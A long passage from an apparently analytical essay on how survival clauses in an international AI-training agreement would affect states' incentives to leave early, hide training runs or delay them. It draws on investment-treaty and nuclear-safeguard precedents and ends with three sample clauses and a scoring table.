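The incentives to leave early, hide runs or delay them all come from the burden the clause places on a departing state. The clause also reassures the other parties by letting them keep inspecting models they would otherwise lose access to. A drafter has to estimate the value of that assurance too, since it may bring in states that would not join an agreement their partners could leave freely.

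### Why investors want a promise that lasts

A host government offers good terms to a foreign investor considering building a power station, because the investor can still go elsewhere. Once the plant is built, the investor can't move it, and the host can raise taxes or seize the plant. Investors foresee this and stay away, so a host that wants the power station gains by making a promise it can't easily take back. The Centre for Trade and Investment Law, an Indian research centre, writes that countries sign investment treaties purportedly to let investors hedge against the risks of long-term ventures.

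Suppose the plant costs 100 and earns 12 a year, so it recovers its cost in a little over eight years. If the host can end the treaty on one year's notice and there is no survival clause, the investor can count on only 12 in protected earnings. A ten-year clause raises that to 132, and a 20-year clause to 252. Before building, the investor needs to know that protected earnings will cover the plant's cost, and a ten-year clause is enough for that.

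### What the clause protects in an AI agreement

A party that slows its own training or opens its facilities to foreign inspectors also makes a sacrifice it cannot undo, because it can't recover the lost months or erase what the inspectors learned. A partner could use its membership to hold rivals back and learn from them while it trained its own models, then leave with those models free of the agreement's rules. The survival clause makes this less attractive by keeping the partner's models under inspection and limits after it leaves.

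However, this protection is narrower than in investment law. When a host state leaves an investment treaty, existing investors most need protection, and the survival clause covers them. A state that has slowed down has most to fear from the training runs its partner will carry out after leaving, which an activity-based clause doesn't cover. Such a clause doesn't stop the former party from trying to get ahead, but it lets the other parties know what that state could do on its exit date, and may stop it from building directly on its old models. The other parties can then better estimate how far ahead it could get and how soon.

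Let v be the value to another party of one year of inspections and limits on one model. In the example, v is 6, which means a state would delay its own training by six months in return for a year of access to one of its partner's old models. A government could estimate v from what it would otherwise spend on intelligence, or on keeping its own programme ready to restart. It should count only what the clause adds to information it would have anyway.

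Models also become less informative as they age. If v starts at 6 and halves each year, five years of access to one model are worth 11.6 units, compared with 30 if v stayed at 6, and the first two years account for 77 per cent of the 11.6. A long survival period may therefore add little reassurance, just as it adds little burden when secrets lose their value quickly.

### Whether states seek longer commitments from partners they trust less

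If survival clauses reassure other parties, governments should want more of them in treaties with partners they trust less. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) tested this on more than 2,500 bilateral investment treaties signed between 1959 and 2018. The paper was later published as *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025), but the figures here come from the January 2024 draft.

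Huikuri and Shim measure a treaty's effective commitment period, which is how long it would still bind a state that tried to leave the day after ratifying it. They add up the initial term when a state may not leave, the notice period and the survival period. The Energy Charter Treaty commits a state for 26 years: five before it can give notice, one of notice and 20 of survival. The example clause and its notice period add up to six years. In the investment treaties, the total ranges from six months to 51 years.

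The treaties also differ in when a state may leave.

| Exit rule | Treaties | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 78 | 3% |
| At any time after an initial term | 1,235 | 49% |
| Only in a set window, otherwise the treaty renews itself | 884 | 35% |

The shares are out of 2,519 treaties and add up to 87 per cent. The draft's text gives no share for the remaining 13 per cent. A government that missed the 12-month window in the treaty between Oman and the Belgium-Luxembourg union, for example, would be committed for another 20 years.

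Huikuri and Shim argue that the country exporting capital usually shapes the terms, but that the terms bind both sides. A long commitment protects its investors but limits its freedom to regulate if foreign investors later come to it. A democratic exporter should therefore accept that limit when its partner is an autocracy, where the risk of expropriation is greater, and ask for easier exit when its partner is another democracy.

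The results fit this argument. Democratic exporters have longer commitment periods with less democratic partners, while autocratic exporters show no such pattern. The difference is modest. In the main model, each extra point on a ten-point scale of the importer's democracy changes the period by 0.154 − 0.042D years, where D is the exporter's own score. For an exporter with a score of 10, the period is about 2.7 years longer with the most autocratic partner than with the most democratic one.

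Governments also seem to learn what such commitments involve. Each earlier investor claim against either country is associated with a commitment about 0.23 years shorter, so a country that had faced ten claims would have commitments about 2.3 years shorter than an otherwise similar country that had faced none.

This is good evidence that negotiators regard long commitments as protection, but weaker evidence that the commitments work, because the study explains what governments wrote into treaties, not what investors then did. The analysis corrects for pairs of countries that never sign a treaty, but such corrections rest on assumptions that are hard to test. It also treats the country with the larger economy as the exporter of investment, although most countries both send and receive it.

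The measure would overstate the commitment in an AI agreement with an activity-based clause. A state that gave notice the day after ratifying and trained no models during the notice period would leave with no surviving obligations, so the example clause would commit it for one year rather than six. The exporter's dilemma would also be harder, because an investment treaty mostly binds the country that receives the investment, but two states that both train large models would face the same burden from the clause.

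The initial term can reassure other parties without any survival clause. The United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris climate agreement, but its exit took effect only in November 2020, because states could not give notice for the first three years and then had to wait another year. Joe Biden won the presidential election that month and later rejoined the agreement, so the United States was outside it for only 107 days. Such a rule keeps both a state's old and new activity under the agreement, but only while the term lasts.

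### Whether investors respond to treaty protection

Studies disagree on whether investment treaties attract investment, partly because governments tend to sign them with countries from which they already expect investment. Withdrawals offer a better test if their timing has little to do with investment. Huikuri and Shim cite Hartmann and Spruk, who found that investors reduced and rerouted their investment in response to terminations.

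That work relied on India's mass withdrawal from investment treaties. India decided to end nearly all of them after losing a case to an Australian investor, but could leave each one only when its terms allowed. Those terms were often decades old, so protection ended at different times for reasons unrelated to recent investment. Hartmann and Spruk compared quarterly investment from 44 countries whose treaties ended between 2013 and 2019 with investment from countries that kept a treaty or never had one. After a treaty ended, investment from the partner country was more than 30 per cent lower than the comparison implied.

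The fall began when protection ended, not when India announced its plans. The end of one country's treaty also had no clear effect on investors from countries that still had a treaty or had never had one. Both results suggest that investors cared about their legal protection and were not merely reacting to a hostile government.

But some of the missing money probably reached India through other countries. Total foreign investment fell by only about 9 per cent in 2017, the year with the most terminations, while investment from countries that kept their treaties rose. Investors can set up a subsidiary in a country that still has a treaty and invest through it. If they did, some of the investment lost from countries without treaties was counted as a gain for the comparison group, and the 30 per cent figure overstates India's loss. Data on individual companies show a clear fall in mergers and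 buyouts but no clear fall in new projects, which are the investments most similar to a power station.

Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin (2023), in *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment*, also found a significant fall in investment. In one of their methods, they compared each country with an artificial one built from a weighted mix of others. Public Citizen, an American group that campaigns against investor arbitration, reached the opposite conclusion from official statistics on India, Ecuador, Bolivia, South Africa and Indonesia. In more than half the cases, investment from former treaty partners rose after termination. A rise doesn't show that ending the treaty did no harm, because investment might have risen more if the treaty had continued. The comparisons with other countries are therefore better evidence for a drafter, though India is a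 single case and investors may be reluctant to leave its large market.

None of these studies isolates the survival clause's effect, but the Indian case offers a hint. India's treaties had survival periods of five to 20 years, and investors had a year's notice, so they could have hurried to invest while new investments still qualified for that protection. Hartmann and Spruk found no significant rise in investment in the six quarters before protection ended. Either investors could not act that quickly, or survival protection alone was not enough to change their plans.

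The evidence supports the general claim that legal protection affects what people will risk. It doesn't provide a value for v, and governments deciding whether to open their laboratories may respond quite differently from companies buying shares.

### Who gains by joining

A state considering an agreement does not know whether it or its partner will be the one to leave. Suppose two states each plan three covered runs. As before, a state that leaves owes 20 units for each run, or 60 in total. If its partner leaves instead, the state gets five years of access to three models, worth 3 × 6 × 5 = 90 units.

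If each state has a 30 per cent chance of leaving, each expects a surviving burden of 0.3 × 60 = 18 and a gain of 0.3 × 90 = 27, so the clause is worth 9 units to each. A state with a 60 per cent chance of leaving, facing a partner with a 20 per cent chance, expects a burden of 36 and a gain of 18.

| Own chance of leaving | Partner's chance | Expected burden | Expected gain | Net value of the clause |
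|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 18 | 27 | +9 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 36 | 18 | −18 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 12 | 54 | +42 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 36 | 54 | +18 |

In this example, a state gains from the clause if its chance of leaving is less than 1.5 times its partner's. The 1.5 is v divided by b, so more states gain as inspections become more informative or less burdensome. Two equally unreliable states both gain, so unreliability deters a state only if its partner is more reliable. The clause is worth little between states that trust each other. If each has a 5 per cent chance of leaving, the net value is 1.5 units.

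A state with a net loss of 18 from the clause may still join. Other benefits of membership may outweigh the loss, and the partner, which gains 42 from the clause, could offer a concession worth 18 or more and still come out ahead.

The number of parties also matters, because if a single agency carries out the inspections, a former party bears the burden only once, however many states benefit. The state with a 60 per cent chance of leaving would break even with two partners like the one in the second row, and gain 18 units with three. A state that plans no covered runs should always favour the clause.

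#### Whether a former party keeps its rights

The table assumes that a state still benefits from its partner's surviving obligations after it has left the agreement, as it would under Article 47 of the Energy Charter Treaty. The example clause doesn't specify who may receive inspection results.

If only current members may receive them, a state gains only when its partner leaves and it stays. If each state has an independent 30 per cent chance of leaving, the expected gain falls to 0.3 × 0.7 × 90 = 18.9, barely more than the burden of 18. At 60 per cent, each would gain 21.6 and lose 36, so neither would want the clause. If the same crisis would make both leave, the gain is close to zero. A state that expects to need reassurance most in such a crisis should check whether it would still be entitled to receive it.

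#### When avoidance removes the reassurance

The gains also depend on the partner training while it is still a member and declaring its runs. In the early-exit calculation, a partner with three runs would leave before training if its chance of leaving were above 0.30, and the other state would then get no assurance about those runs. The expected gain therefore rises with the partner's chance of leaving, reaches 27 units at 0.30, and drops to zero just above that. The gains of 54 units in the table would exist only if something else kept the less reliable state in the agreement until it had trained.

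A longer survival period can make the clause less reassuring. With a partner that has a 25 per cent chance of leaving, a five-year clause is worth 22.5 units. A ten-year clause would be worth twice as much if the partner still trained before deciding whether to leave, but the longer period lowers the threshold for leaving first to 18 per cent. The partner is above that threshold, so it would leave before training and the clause would be worth nothing.

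Under-declaration has a smaller effect. If each state has a 30 per cent chance of leaving and the partner hides one of its three runs, the expected gain falls from 27 to 18, which only just covers an honest state's own burden. A government weighing the clause should therefore estimate how many of its partner's planned runs it would learn about.

### When it helps to deter unreliable states

Economists use the term "screening" for terms that attract some participants and deter others based on something only those participants know. A survival clause can have this effect because a government usually knows more than its partners about how likely it is to leave.

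Screening helps when a member that soon leaves would do more harm than an outsider. It would be better to keep out a state that joined only to use other members' AI infrastructure and then left, or one that joined mainly to see inside other countries' facilities.

A survival clause does harm when it keeps out an unreliable state that the others most need to watch. Suppose a state plans a single run soon after joining and has a 60 per cent chance of leaving after three years. Without the clause, its partners get three years of access, worth 18 units, and a 40 per cent chance of five more years, worth 12, for a total of 30. If it joins with the clause, they get all eight years, worth 48. If the state would certainly join without the clause, the clause leaves its partners worse off when it lowers the chance of joining by more than 37.5 percentage points.

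A refusal is also hard to interpret. If inspections hurt a state three times as much as they hurt the state in the second row, for example because one company's methods had great commercial or military value, it would expect the same burden of 36 with only a 20 per cent chance of leaving. If it refused, its partners might wrongly conclude that it planned to leave.

The clause also does not necessarily deter the states that others trust least from signing. Huikuri and Shim cite earlier research that found democracies more likely than autocracies to withdraw from international organisations. They explain that democratic governments depend on shifting coalitions of voters and so have more reason to stay free to change course. A democracy that expects to obey the clause may hesitate to accept it, while a government that expects to ignore its surviving obligations can sign without concern.

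### Easy exit as a reason to join

Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, compares the right to leave a treaty to insurance. Governments negotiate without knowing how a treaty will turn out, and an exit clause limits what they lose if it turns out badly. Other things being equal, more states should therefore ratify a treaty that they can leave, and they may also accept deeper commitments. Uncertainty about how AI will develop makes this protection particularly valuable, and a survival clause reduces it.

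The option to leave can also discourage secret violations. Helfer points out in *Exiting Treaties* (2005) that a state that announces its withdrawal and follows the rules opens itself to scrutiny, while one that finds withdrawal too burdensome may remain a member and break the rules quietly. This supports the earlier result that a burden that survives withdrawal can encourage a state to hide its runs.

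But Helfer also argues that states wanting to cooperate will invest less in doing so if they fear their partners will leave. He concludes that negotiators should make exit hard enough to discourage opportunism, but not so hard that states refuse to join or violate the treaty when obeying it becomes too burdensome.

Koremenos and Nau (2010) argue in *Exit, No Exit*, according to Huikuri and Shim, that treaties meant to overcome a commitment problem are more likely to have long waiting periods, because one state's early withdrawal reduces what the others gain. Helfer reports that 60 per cent of the 142 agreements in Koremenos and Nau's random sample had an exit clause, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. An agreement on AI training has features of a security agreement, so the sample doesn't suggest that governments will always insist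 on easy exit.

Past withdrawals give some idea of how much the insurance is worth. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Only 191 of the agreements (3.5 per cent) lost any members, and those averaged about eight withdrawals each. Most treaties lose no members, and a few lose many at once. Governments joining an AI agreement might therefore expect that they are unlikely to leave in normal times but likely to leave if the agreement fails. If it failed, they would bear the surviving obligations together, and any right to see each other's inspection results after leaving would matter most.

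A survival clause leaves the right to withdraw intact, so it is less of a deterrent to joining than a rule that forbids exit. How much the clause reduces participation depends on how heavy a burden hesitant states expect it to impose. None of this research measures how survival clauses affect ratification.

### Enforcement without private claimants

Investment treaties let a private company bring a claim without its government's help, as Rockhopper did against Italy. The company has a direct financial interest in the case, and if it wins, it can try to seize the host state's commercial assets in other countries. Its home government does not have to damage relations with the host state to enforce the treaty.

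Investors can bring claims under an investment treaty's survival clause, but an AI agreement would have no such claimants unless its drafters created them. If a former party refused to admit inspectors, other governments would have to impose sanctions or apply other pressure, and bear part of the cost themselves. Each would prefer that another government act, and some might excuse an ally. A former party can foresee this, so the clause would reassure other parties less than the same wording does in an investment treaty.

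In the first row of the table, an honest state expects a burden of 18 units and, if its partner is sure to comply after leaving, a gain of 27. If the partner complies with probability c, the expected gain is 27c, so c must be at least two-thirds for the clause to be worthwhile. If c is one-half, the honest state expects to lose 4.5 units. A drafter should estimate c separately for each likely member, since an average would hide the difference between a state whose courts enforce treaties and one whose government can ignore them.

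States have an advantage over investors because they can respond by restarting their own training or withholding chips, while an investor can usually obtain only money, often years later. Those responses may deter a former party more than a monetary award would, but they can also end the cooperation that the clause was meant to protect.

### Cancelling the clause by agreement

The parties can agree to cancel a survival clause's effect even after its period has begun, so its durability depends on whether they still want to keep it.

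In May 2020, 23 EU member states signed an agreement ending about 130 investment treaties among themselves. Two years earlier, the EU's Court of Justice had ruled that an arbitration clause in one such treaty, between the Netherlands and Slovakia, was incompatible with EU law. The 2020 agreement also cancelled the treaties' survival clauses, including those of treaties that had already ended, and investors who had relied on the remaining years of protection had no vote on it.

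The same governments later sought a similar result under the Energy Charter Treaty. In a March memo, the Veblen Institute (2024), a French research group that campaigns on trade and the environment, urged all departing countries to agree with each other to neutralise the 20-year clause. That June, the EU and nearly all its members declared that the clause did not apply between them, and initialled an agreement to that effect. Arbitration tribunals have usually rejected the EU's view that its law bars claims between its members. Investors from outside the group, such as Japanese or Swiss companies, keep their protection because states cannot cancel other parties' rights by agreeing among themselves.

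The EU governments found neutralisation attractive because each was a potential defendant. They wanted freedom from claims by each other's companies more than protection for their own companies abroad. Those who benefited from the clause had different interests from the governments that could cancel it.

In an AI agreement, the state that benefits from the clause also has to consent to its cancellation, so neutralisation is less likely to take that state by surprise. In the example, five years of access to one model are worth 30 units to the partner, while release would save the former party only 20, so the former party could not offer enough to buy its release. If the access were worth only 15 units to the partner, the two parties could agree on a price between 15 and 20, which would leave the partner better off than keeping the clause. The possibility of selling a waiver therefore does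 not by itself make the clause less valuable to a state that can refuse to sell.

A third country is more exposed because if two large developers agreed to stop inspecting each other's old models, a smaller member that relied on their findings would learn less, even though it kept its formal rights. This risk is greater when national officials carry out the inspections than when an international agency does. Two states may also leave together because both want to train without limits. Each then gains more from being released than from watching the other, and they can cancel their obligations to each other just when everyone else most wants those obligations to last.

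## Choosing wording that weakens the incentives and keeps the reassurance

The example clause has two gaps. It doesn't cover runs that begin after the exit date, and inspectors can apply it only to models they know about. A drafter can close these gaps, or lighten the obligations so that a state gains little by avoiding them. The figures below use the same example as before.

### Binding former parties for more than their past runs

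Suppose a status-based clause requires every former party to declare its large chip clusters and admit inspectors to them for five years, which imposes a total burden of 20 units on any state that has such clusters. A state that is certain to leave bears this burden no matter when it trains, so the burden doesn't affect its timing. For a state that might stay, the burden is another reason not to leave first. With one training run, such a state never gains by leaving first. With three, it gains only if its chance of leaving exceeds 0.94, compared with 0.30 under the example clause.

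A state also gains little by hiding or holding back a run, because the surviving burden is the same either way. But a state may move its chips abroad before the exit date, and some states may decide not to join. A country that uses large data centres only for ordinary services and has a 0.3 chance of leaving would have an expected burden of 6 units, while the example clause would impose none on it.

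A narrower change is to cover runs begun within a set time after exit, such as 24 months. Take a state that has one run planned and is certain to leave. If it trains as a member, it loses 25 units, 5 during membership and 20 afterwards. Without the change, leaving first would lose it only 12 units, from the delay. With the change, it would lose 12 + 20 = 32, so it would do better to train before leaving.

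The state could also leave and wait for the 24 months to pass, in which case it would lose 36 units. With one run, waiting is worse than training as a member if the window is longer than 13 months. With three runs, the state would lose 75 units by training as a member, so waiting out the 24 months is still better if it is certain to leave. The window does raise the threshold for leaving first from 0.30 to 0.57. Even with a five-year window, the state would have a small incentive to leave early, because it would lose 72 units instead of 75.

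This option reassures the other parties most, because they have most to fear from training runs started after exit. But it also binds a state that never trained a model as a member. A government might join with no AI industry, leave over an unrelated dispute, and start its first covered run a year later, when it would have to admit inspectors. If the chance of this is 0.3, its expected burden is 6 units instead of none, which makes joining less attractive. Governments that value exit as insurance may object more strongly, because the emergency that made them leave could also be the reason they need a new model.

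The window also gives states a new date to plan around, and some runs will begin in month 25. The clause should therefore define the start of a run as the first computation that contributes to the finished model. Otherwise a state could start a run earlier and call its first months an experiment.

### Notice and preparation

A 24-month notice period almost removes the incentive for a state with one run to leave first. But if inspection ends at exit, it can lead the state to hide the run instead. The long notice period also makes joining less attractive to governments that want to be able to leave quickly. Helfer reports that treaties most often require six or 12 months' notice, so states would probably resist a demand for 24.

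Notice also deters less when a state prepares in advance. The data centre described earlier was nine months from completion, so the state lost only three months. To prevent this, a clause can treat a run as carried out during membership if the state installed the chips for it before the exit date. A state certain to leave would then lose 3 + 20 = 23 units by leaving first, instead of 3. That is still slightly less than the 25 it would lose by training as a member, but the threshold for leaving first rises from 0.56 to 0.96.

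Installed chips are easier to verify than a government's intentions. But a rule based on chips alone would also cover a cluster that someone bought to run a search engine. Such a rule could discourage ordinary investment, or lead a state to rent chips abroad for its first training run after leaving the agreement.

Drafters should also decide how often a state may revoke its notice of withdrawal. Unlimited revocation allows a state to give notice as a precaution before every election. If the treaty allowed one revocation every five years, states would give notice less often, but a state that had already used its revocation might have to complete a withdrawal it regretted.

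### When to start the survival period

Starting the survival period at each run instead of at exit weakens the incentive to leave early, as the earlier thresholds of 0.97 and 0.50 showed. It also gives states more reason to declare their runs. A state that leaves three years after its run has only two years of obligations left, so hiding the run saves it 13 units instead of 25. With a penalty of 100 units, it will declare the run if the chance of detection is at least 13 per cent, and inspectors have a 14 per cent chance of detecting it even if they lose access at exit.

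The undecided state with one run and an election in six months also has less reason to wait. If it trains now and leaves 18 months later, 3.5 years of obligations remain. Its expected loss is 12 units if it trains now, compared with 14.5 if it waits without giving notice. Giving notice as a precaution and then waiting would lower the loss slightly further, to 11.5, so a limit on revoking notice would help here too.

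States that train regularly will find this version easier to accept because their total surviving burden stops growing, but their partners get less from it. Access to a model after exit is worth 12 units instead of 30 if the state leaves three years after the run, and nothing if it leaves after five. A compromise is to count five years from each run but guarantee at least two years from exit. The state with ten annual runs would then have a surviving burden of 104 units when it left, compared with 60 and 200 under the two simpler rules.

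Investment treaties offer precedents for survival periods of almost any length. *Terminating a Bilateral Investment Treaty* (Bernasconi-Osterwalder, Brewin and colleagues, 2020) reports that of about 2,500 treaties mapped by a UN body, 56 per cent have a survival period of ten years, 20 per cent have 15 years and 15 per cent have 20 years. Only 3 per cent have five years, though India chose that length for its 2015 model treaty. Almost 3 per cent have no survival clause.

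### Letting inspectors look for undeclared runs

The declaration calculation supported letting inspection last as long as the limits, but it assumed that inspectors could still find undeclared runs after a state left. The example clause lets them inspect only models from covered runs, and a state that has hidden a run can deny that any such model exists. The inspectors' chance of finding the run may then stay at 14 per cent instead of rising to 34, in which case the state does better to hide the run than to declare it.

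A nuclear agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 has a similar weakness, according to the Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the deal. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would have to give 24 hours' notice to visit sites where the two countries cooperate, or two hours' notice if they were already there. If a visit did not answer their questions, the two governments would have to consult with the agency. But the agreement does not appear to give inspectors access to undeclared sites. After inspectors missed secret nuclear work in Iraq and North Korea, the IAEA designed a stricter set of inspection rules, the Additional Protocol, to provide such access, but Saudi Arabia has not accepted it.

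A survival clause should therefore allow challenge inspections wherever there is credible evidence of an undeclared run. This weakens the incentive to hide runs, but it gives a state that would leave out of fear for its secrets more reason to leave early. Some states may also be less willing to join, because foreign inspectors could enter sites unrelated to their time as members. Limiting these inspections to a few a year, or requiring an independent panel to approve each one, would reduce that fear.

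### Different periods for declared and undeclared runs

A clause can raise the penalty for hiding a run by attaching longer obligations to undeclared runs, but this can't make up for weak inspection. If inspectors lose access at exit, the penalty would have to rise from 100 to 175 units before the state declared the run. At 4 units per year of obligations, that increase would take almost 19 more years. If inspectors keep full access for five years, a penalty of 74 units is enough.

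Longer obligations are better at stopping a state from hiding a run and waiting for its obligations to expire. Under the example clause, a state whose hidden run is discovered four years after exit has only one year of obligations left. Counting five years from discovery removes that advantage. But states that fear making an honest mistake or being falsely accused will be less willing to join, and a state that has already hidden a run will have more reason to keep it secret. The clause should therefore treat late declarations more leniently if they arrive before the exit date, especially when a company misled its government.

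The opposite approach is to reduce the burden on states that declare their runs early and in full. If runs declared before they begin carry three years of obligations instead of five, the burden a state avoids by hiding a run falls from 25 units to 17. States also have less reason to leave early or put off runs, and joining becomes easier. The other parties lose two years of access to each model. That is 40 per cent of the value of access if the value stays the same each year, but only 10 per cent if it halves each year. A state should lose the shorter period if inspectors later find that it left something out. Otherwise the rule would reward declarations that only look complete. Horn's result on short periods is another reason for caution, because a former party may put off a safety repair if its obligations will soon end.

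A treaty can also make exit depend on a complete final declaration. According to Helfer, a withdrawal that doesn't meet the treaty's conditions has no effect, and the state remains a party. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 delay the withdrawal of a state at war until peace returns and the state has finished releasing and repatriating the people they protect. An AI agreement could delay exit until the agency had registered every model from a covered run. It would need a deadline for this, so that the other parties could not keep a state in the treaty by delaying registration.

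### Releasing a former party

States may be more willing to join if the clause releases them when others leave or break the agreement. But they then lose its reassurance when the agreement fails. Suppose two states each have three planned runs and a 0.3 chance of leaving, and half of the exits would occur in a general collapse that releases everyone. The release cuts each state's expected burden from 18 to 9 units and its expected gain from 27 to 13.5, so the net value of the clause halves.

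Release also weakens the incentive to leave first, because a state that waits for another to go may then leave without obligations. But one departure may set off several more. Release also gives a state a reason to put off a run until it knows whether others will leave.

A narrower rule would release a former party only if states with most of the agreement's computing capacity had left. If one state breached the agreement, the other parties could suspend its right to see inspection results while inspections continued for everyone else. An independent body should decide whether a breach occurred, because a state that wants to be released can always accuse another of a breach.

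A departing state could be released from only part of its surviving obligations. Bernasconi-Osterwalder and colleagues suggest that a state leaving an investment treaty could propose shortening the survival period to between two and five years, or keeping its length but removing the most troublesome guarantees. Similarly, an AI agreement could lift the limits on old models but continue inspections, which would preserve much of the reassurance. Ending inspections while keeping the limits would repeat the worst combination in the declaration calculation.

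### Nuclear safeguards that outlast supply agreements

Nuclear supply agreements are a working example of obligations tied to an object. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a country that receives American nuclear material or equipment must guarantee that safeguards (inspections and accounting) will continue for as long as the material or equipment remains under its jurisdiction or control. This applies "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", and even if the agreement ends. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) describe these safeguards as continuing in perpetuity in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, but a country can end them by giving up the material.

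The guarantee also covers plutonium and enriched uranium that the country produces with what it received. An AI agreement could similarly attach obligations to chips that members supply and to models trained on them. A state could not avoid these obligations by leaving before it trained a model, because they would cover any training run on supplied chips, even after it left. The obligations on the chips would end when the chips wore out. The obligations on the models would be harder to enforce, because a copy of a model is easier to hide than a fuel rod.

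Such a clause works best for states that depend on others for their chips. It would hardly bind the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. It also would not cover what a state makes for itself. In the nuclear case, press reports cited by the Arms Control Association suggest that Saudi Arabia might be free to develop its own uranium enrichment after ten years if a joint study does not support an American-built plant. The association presumes that the safeguards agreement with the United States would not cover that programme.

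#### The dispute over Tarapur

The Tarapur power station in India shows why the wording matters. The United States helped build it under a 1963 agreement that required safeguards. *Full official text and key features of U.S.-India reprocessing agreement* (Chellaney, 2010) states that the United States cut off cooperation in the mid-1970s and left the plant stranded. The agreement was due to expire in October 1993. In a press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education, India's Atomic Energy Commission claimed that expiry would automatically free the plant from international safeguards and allow India to reprocess the spent fuel. An American official disputed the right to reprocess.

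India and the IAEA settled the safeguards question with new commitments. They exchanged letters in October and December 1993, and the IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994), which took effect on 1 March 1994, then covered all the material that had been under the earlier arrangements. Inspections continued because India agreed to them again, and a less willing government might have refused.

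States that replace an agreement can close this gap in the new text. A clause between the United States and Indonesia, reproduced in Law Insider's *Cessation of Cooperation Sample Clauses*, ends their 1960 agreement and applies the new one to material and equipment the old one covered. The parties to an AI agreement should do the same for models covered by the old agreement, or a renegotiation could accidentally leave those models uncovered.

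### What the other parties can enforce

After a state leaves, it is bound only by what it accepted as a member and by general international law. If the remaining parties later lower the compute threshold from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, they cannot impose the new threshold on the state that left. The clause should therefore fix the definitions and thresholds that apply after exit, usually those in force on the exit date. A state that wants to be able to explain the clause to its parliament may also prefer this, because it would know the most the clause could require.

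Liability for old breaches is easier to preserve. Helfer reports that when Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission kept jurisdiction over acts from before the exit took effect, even if their effects appeared only later. An AI agreement would also have to keep its dispute body open to claims about runs that took place before exit but came to light afterward. The trade agreement between Canada and the EU does this by giving investors three years to bring claims under the investment treaties it replaced, over how a government treated them while those treaties were in force.

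If the former party ignores a ruling, international law allows countermeasures, meaning that an injured state may stop performing some duty it owes to the state that broke the rules. The response must be proportionate, must not involve force, and should end when the breach ends. If the remaining parties owe the former party nothing, they have no duty to suspend, but they can still withhold chips or other favours they were never obliged to provide.

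American nuclear law relies on the threat of lost benefits. The U.S. Code makes continued supply to countries without nuclear weapons depend on IAEA safeguards for all their peaceful nuclear activities. It also requires agreements to let the United States demand the return of what it supplied if such a country tests a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement. Both threats are weaker if another supplier steps in. India bought fuel for Tarapur from France after the American agreement expired, according to India Environment Portal's *US lifts embargo*, and the United States had not taken back the spent fuel.

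An AI agreement could let former parties keep some benefits, such as access to shared computing, for as long as they comply. In the example, a former party with one run owes 20 units, so benefits worth 20 would be just enough to make compliance worthwhile. With three runs it owes 60, twice the full value of membership, so the threat of losing benefits would not be enough on its own to make it comply.

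States also lose less by leaving if they keep benefits after exit. If a state with one run retains 20 of the 30 units that membership is worth, the threshold for leaving first falls from 0.74 to 0.57. The drafter can avoid this by continuing benefits only for former parties that also declare their new runs. A state that left to escape inspection would then have to declare those runs or lose the benefits.

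### Three sample clauses

Three sample clauses combine these options in different ways. The short clause is meant to be easy to join:

> For three years from the exit date, a former Party shall accept inspection of each model from a covered run in its jurisdiction while it was a Party, and shall observe the agreed limits on that model. If it did not fully declare the run before the exit date, these duties last for five years from the day inspectors identify the run. For three years from the exit date, inspectors may visit any site in its territory where they have credible evidence of an undeclared run. The thresholds in force on the exit date apply.

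The window clause also reaches runs that begin soon after exit:

> A former Party shall declare, accept inspection of, and observe the agreed limits on each model from a covered run that began in its jurisdiction while it was a Party or within 24 months after the exit date. These duties last for five years from the exit date. A run begins with the first computation that contributes to the finished model. During the five years, inspectors may visit any site in the former Party's territory where they have credible evidence of an undeclared run. The thresholds in force on the exit date apply.

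The all-parties clause covers chips and leaves old models unrestricted:

> For five years from the exit date, every former Party shall declare once a year each chip cluster in its territory above the size stated in the Annex and admit inspectors to it, whether or not the former Party carried out a covered run. Inspectors may also visit any site where they have credible evidence of an undeclared cluster, or of a covered run that the former Party failed to declare while a Party. The thresholds in force on the exit date apply.

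The table scores them against the original example.

| Clause | Early exit: pays above this chance of leaving (one run / three runs) | Under-declaration: detection chance needed / actual | Delay: longest wait worth accepting (one run / three runs) | Reassurance: expected value of a partner's obligations (0.25 / 0.5 chance of leaving) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.74 / 0.30 | 25% / 14% | 6.5 / 31.5 months | 22.5 / 0 |
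| Short clause | 0.88 / 0.41 | 17% / 26% | 2.5 / 19.5 months | 13.5 / 0 |
| Window clause | Never / 0.57 | 25% / 34% | None / 19.5 months | 22.5 / 45 |
| All-parties clause | Never / 0.94 | 5% / 34% | None / 1.5 months | 15 / 30 |

The under-declaration column assumes a state that has one run and will certainly leave in three years, with a penalty of 100 units for hiding the run. The delay column assumes a state with an even chance of leaving. The reassurance column assumes a partner that has three runs and does not hold them back. For the all-parties clause, it also assumes that a year of access to a former party's chip clusters is worth 12 units, as much as access to two models. If that access were worth only 6 units, the clause's row would show 7.5 and 15.

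The all-parties clause weakens all three incentives the most, but it places no limits on models a state has already trained. The window clause gives the most reassurance about a partner that may well leave. The short clause gives little reassurance about such a partner if it still has several training runs planned, because the partner would leave before training.

The clauses also differ in the surviving burden a new member can expect. A state with three planned runs and a 0.3 chance of leaving expects 10.8 units under the short clause, 18 under the window clause and 6 under the all-parties clause. A state that plans no runs as a member expects none under the short clause, 6 units under the window clause if it would train one model soon after leaving, and 6 under the all-parties clause if it has large clusters. Drafters could therefore start with the window clause if a few large developers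 worry most about each other, and with the short clause if they need many hesitant members.

### Signs that a clause is misfiring

Once a clause is in force, the parties can look for signs of the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. None of these signs is conclusive, especially when only a handful of states are involved.

Withdrawal notices that cluster shortly before planned runs suggest that states are leaving to avoid the obligations. The parties can compare notice dates with the dates when chips are delivered and new data centres get power. A single match is weak evidence, because if a state starts a covered run every two years, half of all possible notice dates fall within the 12 months before a run. If three such states each gave notice, all three notices would fall within that window by chance one time in eight.

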